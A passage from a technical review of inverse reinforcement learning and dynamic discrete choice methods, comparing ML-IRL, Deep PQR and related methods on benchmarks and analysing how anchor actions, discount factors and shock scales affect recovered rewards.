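| Humanoid | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,400 | 5,149 | 5,282 |

With one trajectory, a version of ML-IRL performed best on every robot, but which version varied by robot. With five trajectories, the state-action version performed best on four robots and f-IRL performed best on the humanoid. Among the state-only methods, f-IRL did better on four of the five robots. Maximizing likelihood therefore has no clear advantage over matching states, and many of the gaps are small.

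Behavioural cloning did badly with one trajectory, scoring below 800 on every robot. This may partly reflect its setup, since it scored −2 on Half-Cheetah in the 2022 paper but 2,799 in the 2023 paper, also with one trajectory. This comparison omits AIRL because it performed poorly even after much tuning.

For the offline method, Zeng and colleagues used three of the robots and public transition data from a benchmark called D4RL. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, the "replay" data from the course of its training, and the "medium-expert" data also include transitions from an expert. The rivals were cloning, ValueDICE, which imitates the expert without estimating a reward, and CLARE, another offline IRL method with a world model. These are the scores with 5,000 expert decisions, or five trajectories:

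| Robot | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE, best of three datasets | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on Half-Cheetah and a smaller one on Walker, whichever transition data it used. It never came first on Hopper. Zeng and colleagues describe the shortfalls there as small, but with medium data it scored 20 per cent below ValueDICE. With 10,000 expert decisions the gap widened to 29 per cent, because ValueDICE improved and offline ML-IRL hardly did.

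Cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations, while offline ML-IRL also used transition data, with a million records in the medium set alone. Offline ML-IRL's strong results therefore show that transition data are useful when demonstrations are scarce. CLARE had the same data, so comparing it with offline ML-IRL is a better test of the method. Zeng and colleagues attribute CLARE's low scores to the fact that it matches all the recorded behaviour, most of which is not the expert's.

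### What the transfer tests reveal about the reward

A high score in the original environment is weak evidence that the estimated reward is correct, because every shaped version of the reward would train the same policy. ML-IRL recovered the reward accurately in the bus-engine comparison with GLADIUS, but it was given the true transitions and a reward formula with only two unknowns. The robot studies don't compare the estimated rewards with the simulator's, although those are available.

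Zeng and colleagues' best evidence comes from the ant with two disabled legs, a test that Fu and colleagues designed for AIRL. Zeng and colleagues gave each method one trajectory from a healthy ant. In "reward transfer", the method learned a reward in the healthy ant's environment, and they then used that reward to train a new policy for the disabled ant. In "data transfer", the method ran in the disabled ant's environment from the start, while fitting the healthy ant's behaviour.

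| Method | Reward transfer | Data transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL, state-only | 188 | 222 |
| f-IRL | 156 | 189 |
| AIRL | 130 | −5 |
| IQ-Learn | −1 | −12 |
| Training on the true reward | 320 | 320 |

Reward transfer is the more informative of the two because the reward has to work under transitions that weren't used to estimate it. ML-IRL reached 59 per cent of the score from training on the true reward, against 49 per cent for f-IRL and 41 per cent for AIRL. The learned reward therefore captured something useful about the task, but it was a poor substitute for the true one. These scores come from a single pair of environments, and the papers don't report how much they varied between runs.

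This test used only the state-only version. Its reward can't absorb arbitrary shaping, so the restriction to states may explain much of its success. The state-action version's reward can absorb such shaping. That version did better on most of the robots with five trajectories, but these papers never test it under changed transitions.

Zeng and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's failure to a Q-function that doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. But IQ-Learn calculates its reward from Q, so the two satisfy the equation by construction. Kang attributes the failure to the undetermined level of Q in each state. If Kang is right, ML-IRL with a state-action reward could fail in the same way.

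In another transfer test in the 2023 paper, Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from the medium-expert data, used it to label the transitions in the replay data, and trained a new policy on the labelled transitions. According to the plots, the new policy did about as well as one from running offline ML-IRL directly. This shows that the reward network gives usable values on a dataset it wasn't trained on. But the robot and its physics were the same in both datasets, so the test couldn't have detected a wrong normalization.

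## Checking a recovered reward

Analysts often test a recovered reward on held-out choices. This tests the estimated policy but not the anchor, because every shaped version of a reward predicts the same choices. In the running example of a firm that can enter or leave a market, the reward with no payment on leaving and the reward with a payment of 1 assign the same likelihood to any new record.

Solving the model again with the recovered reward catches calculation errors, but not a wrong anchor payoff, discount factor or shock scale, because the other rewards adjust to fit the same choices.

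### When the decision-maker rarely takes the anchor

Suppose the decision-maker takes the anchor with probability 0.01 and the analyst estimates 0.005. The term −log π(a₀|s) is then too high by log 2, or 0.69. To see how this affects the rewards, let e(s) be the error in that term and v(s) the resulting error in V(s). The anchor equation gives

v(s) = e(s) + βE[v(s')|s,a₀]

The reward of any other action is then wrong by

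v(s) − βE[v(s')|s,a]

plus the error in that action's own log-probability, which is tiny if the action is common.

If e(s) is 0.69 in every state and β = 0.9, v is 0.69/(1 − 0.9) = 6.93 everywhere. The recovered reward of every non-anchor action is then too high by 6.93 − 0.9 × 6.93 = 0.69. This shift matters because the anchor keeps its assumed reward, so every other action looks better relative to it.

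If the error varies between states, v(s) can lie anywhere between −6.93 and 6.93, and the error in a reward can reach 6.93 + 0.9 × 6.93 = 13.2. This happens only if the analyst estimates the anchor's probability as 0.005 in one group of states and 0.02 in another, the anchor keeps the decision-maker within a group, and the other action moves it to the other group. If all the errors are underestimates, the error in a reward is at most 6.93. The bound that Geng and colleagues prove for *Deep PQR* is 13.9 here, because it also allows an error of 0.69 in the other action's log-probability.

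Actual errors depend on where the anchor action leads. Suppose incumbents in the example leave with probability 0.01, the analyst estimates 0.005, and the estimate for firms outside is correct. Leaving takes the firm outside, where V is correct, so V inside is too high by only 0.69. The reward for staying is then too high by 0.07, and the reward for entering is too low by 0.62. An error in the probability of a rare action that isn't the anchor matters less because it affects only that action's reward in that state.

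Errors of this size are common in small samples. If the data contain 400 visits to a state, an anchor with probability 0.01 should appear about four times, but in roughly a quarter of such samples it appears at most twice. Reducing the standard error of the anchor's estimated log-probability to 0.1 takes about 10,000 visits.

Clipping the estimated probabilities at a minimum can reduce the error or increase it. If the true probability is 0.01, a minimum of 0.01 would happen to correct the estimate of 0.005 exactly, but a minimum of 0.05 would make −log π(a₀|s) too low by 1.61, however much data the analyst had. An analyst who clips should report how often the minimum applies and repeat the estimation with half the minimum. If the rewards change a lot, the minimum is determining them, and a more common action with a known payoff would be a better anchor in the states where the minimum applies.

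### Estimating the discount factor

Analysts usually assume a standard discount factor β, such as 0.95, because whatever value they choose, some reward fits the recorded choices. The assumed value may be wrong for the people being studied, since estimated discount factors vary substantially across populations and kinds of choice.

To estimate β, an analyst needs something that changes the future without changing the current reward. The assumption that a variable does this is called an exclusion restriction, and Abbring and Daljord (2020) study it in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*. In one of their examples, from American drug insurance, patients paid a quarter of their drug costs until their yearly total reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Patients who looked ahead would cut back as they neared $2,510, and those who ignored the future would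 do so only after passing it.

The calculation is short for the example firm. Suppose a second market has the same reward for entering, but a tax applies from a firm's second year. Firms outside this market stay out with probability 0.61, and incumbents leave with probability 0.40. "Out" pays zero and leads outside from either state, so V(2) − V(1) is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. That is 0.42 here and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 in the original market. The log-odds of entering are −0.45 here and 0 in the original market. Setting the two rewards for entering equal gives

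0 − 0.92β = −0.45 − 0.42β

so β is about 0.9.

There is only one solution because choosing "out" next year erases the effect of this year's choice, which makes the equation linear in β. The same holds for many stopping and replacement problems. In general the equation is nonlinear, and Abbring and Daljord show that several discount factors can satisfy it, though only finitely many if we exclude values very close to 1. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, β can be either 0.34 or 0.95. The same choices then imply a reward of 0.08 or 0.28 for the first action in the two states where the restriction applies. A low β with large differences in future value can produce the same behaviour as a high β with small ones.

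Estimating β this way still requires an anchor. Abbring and Daljord assume that the analyst knows the anchor's payoff in every state, up to a constant. In the two-market example, an unknown payment on leaving would cancel if it were the same in both markets. But a taxed business may well sell for less. If leaving paid 0.2 more in the untaxed market, the same choices would imply β = 0.64.

To estimate the discount factor β, Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features instead of using an exclusion restriction. The sum has fewer weights than the choices could determine if β were known. For each trial β, they fit the weights by least squares and record the remaining misfit. If only one β brings the misfit to zero, that β is the estimate. If the misfit curve is flat along the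 bottom, the data can't determine β.

They prove that this estimate doesn't depend on the normalization, and their simulations of a two-firm entry game are consistent with this. The true β was 0.9, the entry cost 0.2 and the exit payment 0.1. With 10,000 observations, the average estimate of β was 0.90 whether they assumed an exit payment of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The estimated entry cost was 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 respectively, so the entry cost minus the exit payment was always 0.10, the true value. But the method needs a lot of data. With 100 observations, the average estimate of β was 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

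The proof assumes the formula is correct and covers payoffs that the formula includes but the choices can't separate. In the two-market example, a formula with one exit payment for both markets gives β = 0.9 whatever that payment is, while a formula with separate payments leaves β undetermined.

Decision-makers may also discount more heavily between today and tomorrow than between later days. A model of this behavior has two discount factors, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

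Geng and colleagues tested how assuming the wrong discount factor β affects Deep PQR. They simulated decision-makers with a ten-dimensional state and true β values of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and ran Deep PQR with β = 0.9 each time. The error was smallest when the assumed value was correct. When the true β was 0, maximum-entropy IRL did better than Deep PQR, as expected, because Q is then the reward. Both wrong assumptions were very far off, and the test doesn't cover the more usual uncertainty between values such as 0.9 and 0.95.

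### The scale of the shocks

Most methods also set the scale of the shocks, α, to one, because the choices don't determine it separately from the scale of the reward.

With a zero anchor, α only rescales the rewards. Setting it to 2 in the example doubles the reward for entering from −0.82 to −1.65 and the reward for staying from 0.56 to 1.12. With a nonzero anchor, changing α does more than rescale the rewards, because the anchor's known payoff stays fixed. If leaving pays 1, the two rewards are −1.72 and 0.66 at α = 1, but −2.55 and 1.22 at α = 2. Geng and colleagues give a general formula for this case, but their derivation treats the anchor's payoff as the same in every state. The correct formula replaces their term g(s)/(1 − β) with the discounted total payoff from taking the anchor action in every period.

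They also ran Deep PQR with α = 1 on decision-makers whose true α was 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The error rose sharply when the true α was 0.1, and they concluded that the method may be more sensitive to α than to β. But most of this error comes from the units of the reward. With a zero anchor and a perfectly estimated policy, assuming α = 1 when it is 0.1 makes every reward exactly ten times too large. The recovered reward would still predict choices correctly, but not the response to a subsidy whose amount is known in the true units.

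Their remedy is to use an outside source to find the average reward in the data, then choose α to match it. A single known payoff can also determine α. If incumbents in the example earn $2 million a year, their reward of 0.56 corresponds to $2 million, so one unit of reward is worth about $3.6 million. Because the analyst has used that figure to set the scale, testing the reward requires a different one.

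### Moving a reward to another anchor

Researchers often compare methods by their reward errors, even though the methods use different normalizations. Geng and colleagues tried to make their comparison fair by subtracting each competing method's estimated reward for the anchor action from its estimated rewards for all actions in the same state. This makes the anchor's reward zero, as in Deep PQR, but the adjusted reward isn't equivalent to the original estimate when actions affect the next state.

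Take the example with a payment of 1 on leaving. This reward is equivalent to the zero-anchor one, so a correct conversion should recover −0.82 for entering and 0.56 for staying. Subtraction doesn't:

| | Outside: out | Outside: in | Inside: out | Inside: in | Probability of entering | Probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of 1 on leaving | 0 | −1.72 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
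| After subtraction | 0 | −1.72 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| After correct conversion | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Subtracting 1 from both rewards inside the market doesn't affect the choice between them this year. But it makes being inside less valuable, so firms become less willing to enter and to stay. The correct conversion compensates for this in the earlier period:

1. Let c(s) be the estimated reward for the anchor minus the payoff it should have.
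2. Solve Φ(s) = c(s) + βE[Φ(s')|s,a₀] for Φ.
3. Subtract Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a] from the reward of every action.

In the example, c and Φ are both 0 outside and 1 inside, which gives the last row of the table. In general, simple subtraction differs from the correct result by

β(E[Φ(s')|s,a₀] − E[Φ(s')|s,a])

which is −0.9 in both states here. It is zero when the action doesn't affect the next state, when β = 0, or when Φ is constant. If the analyst doesn't know the transition probabilities, step 2 can use repeated regressions on the records that follow the anchor, as Deep PQR does, and step 3 needs one more regression.

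This conversion assumes that the original reward reproduces the policy at the same β. The output of maximum-entropy IRL doesn't, because it is a Q-function. For such a method, the analyst can instead compute the policy from the output and use that policy in the anchor equation.

### Comparisons with methods that had no anchor

In Deep PQR's main simulation, each action moves the decision-maker to a different state, so subtraction was the wrong conversion for maximum-entropy IRL and AIRL. For maximum-entropy IRL, subtraction turns the Q-function into the log-odds. In the market example, the method would be judged on rewards of 0 and 1.39 when the true ones are −0.82 and 0.56, even if its policy were perfect. Applying the anchor equation to that same policy would recover the reward exactly.

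Geng and colleagues gave the third competing method, SPL-GD, the true Q-function and value function because the original method can't handle continuous states. That was an advantage, but they then handicapped the method by fitting a linear reward to the results. If that regression had no products of state and action, subtracting the reward for action 0 would have removed every state variable from the estimate, even though the true reward depends on the state.

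For the comparison of Q-functions, maximum-entropy IRL also received the true Q-value at one point. This helped considerably, but a single value can't determine the unknown level in every state.

The comparison shows that ignoring the anchor makes the recovered reward less accurate, which supports Geng and colleagues' main argument. But it doesn't establish that Deep PQR uses an anchor better than a simpler method would. To test that, researchers would have to give every method the same anchor and convert the results correctly.

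The same issue affects the bus-engine comparison in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, where behavioural cloning had no anchor. With 1,000 trajectories, its reward error was 72 per cent, against 0.52 per cent for GLADIUS. The paper's counts of how often the manager kept or replaced the engine at each mileage give an estimate of the policy, which is all that cloning tries to provide. Putting these counts into the anchor equation, with the true replacement cost of 5 and the true transition probabilities, gives these costs of keeping an engine:

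| Mileage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Choice counts with the anchor equation | 0.96 | 2.00 | 3.02 | 4.07 | 4.93 |

The average error over all decisions, including replacements, is about 1.8 per cent. This calculation used the transition probabilities, which GLADIUS didn't have, and it scores the estimates on the same decisions used to produce them. Even so, most of the gap between 72 per cent and 0.52 per cent must come from the missing anchor and not from a poor model of the manager's behaviour. A fairer baseline would combine a cloned policy with the same anchor and a regression for the next state's value.

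### Tests that can expose a wrong reward

Simulated data let the analyst compare the estimates with a known reward. The simulation should resemble the real data in size, in how often the decision-maker takes the anchor, and in which states are rare. One way to do this is to treat the recovered reward as the truth, simulate many datasets from it, and estimate the reward again from each. The spread of the results shows how much errors in the probabilities of rare events matter. The analyst should report errors for the anchor separately from errors for the other actions.

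However, the analyst can't learn whether the anchor assumption holds in reality from a simulation in which it holds by construction. The analyst can at least simulate plausible violations, such as an exit payment that varies with demand, and measure the resulting prediction error.

A change in transition probabilities can provide evidence about the real anchor. The analyst estimates the reward from choices before the change, predicts the choices after it, and compares the predictions with the observed choices. The test is useful only if the prediction depends on the anchor's payoff, so a subsidy of a known amount would not work as the change.

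If a regulator starts rejecting half of all entrants at the entrants' expense, the example's two rewards give different predicted probabilities of trying to enter, 0.44 and 0.39. Even if the earlier estimates were exact, the analyst would need roughly 600 decisions by outside firms for an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the wrong prediction at the 5 per cent level. The test also assumes that firms understand the new rule and that the regulator does not change their payoffs. If either assumption is false, or β is wrong, a prediction could fail even when the anchor is correct.

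An analyst can test some assumptions without changing the environment. Abbring and Daljord show that exclusion restrictions can conflict with the recorded choices, although the unrestricted model never does. Suppose an analyst assumes that entering the example market gives the same reward in the first year as staying in it. With the reward for "out" fixed at zero, the rewards for entering and staying differ by 1.39 at every β, so the assumption is inconsistent with the recorded choices.

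A test of a recovered reward may check only some of the assumptions behind it. Komarova and colleagues estimated 25 costs of changing capacity in the American cement industry, once with a full model of profits and once directly from choice probabilities. A statistical test found no difference between the two sets. This supports their model of profits, but it can't confirm that having no capacity has a payoff of zero, because both sets rely on that assumption.

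The most direct test is to compare the recovered reward with independently measured payoffs. Komarova and colleagues point to Myrto Kalouptsidi's work on shipping, which used the prices of second-hand ships to estimate scrap values and entry costs. Where resale prices are unavailable, accounts and construction bills may help. In the example, the entry cost is 2.5 times the yearly profit if leaving pays nothing, but 3.6 times if it pays 1. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the shocks, so the analyst can compare it with the same ratio calculated from dollar figures. With a zero anchor, the ratio stays below 3 for every β below one, so a wrong discount factor couldn't explain a measured ratio of 3.6.
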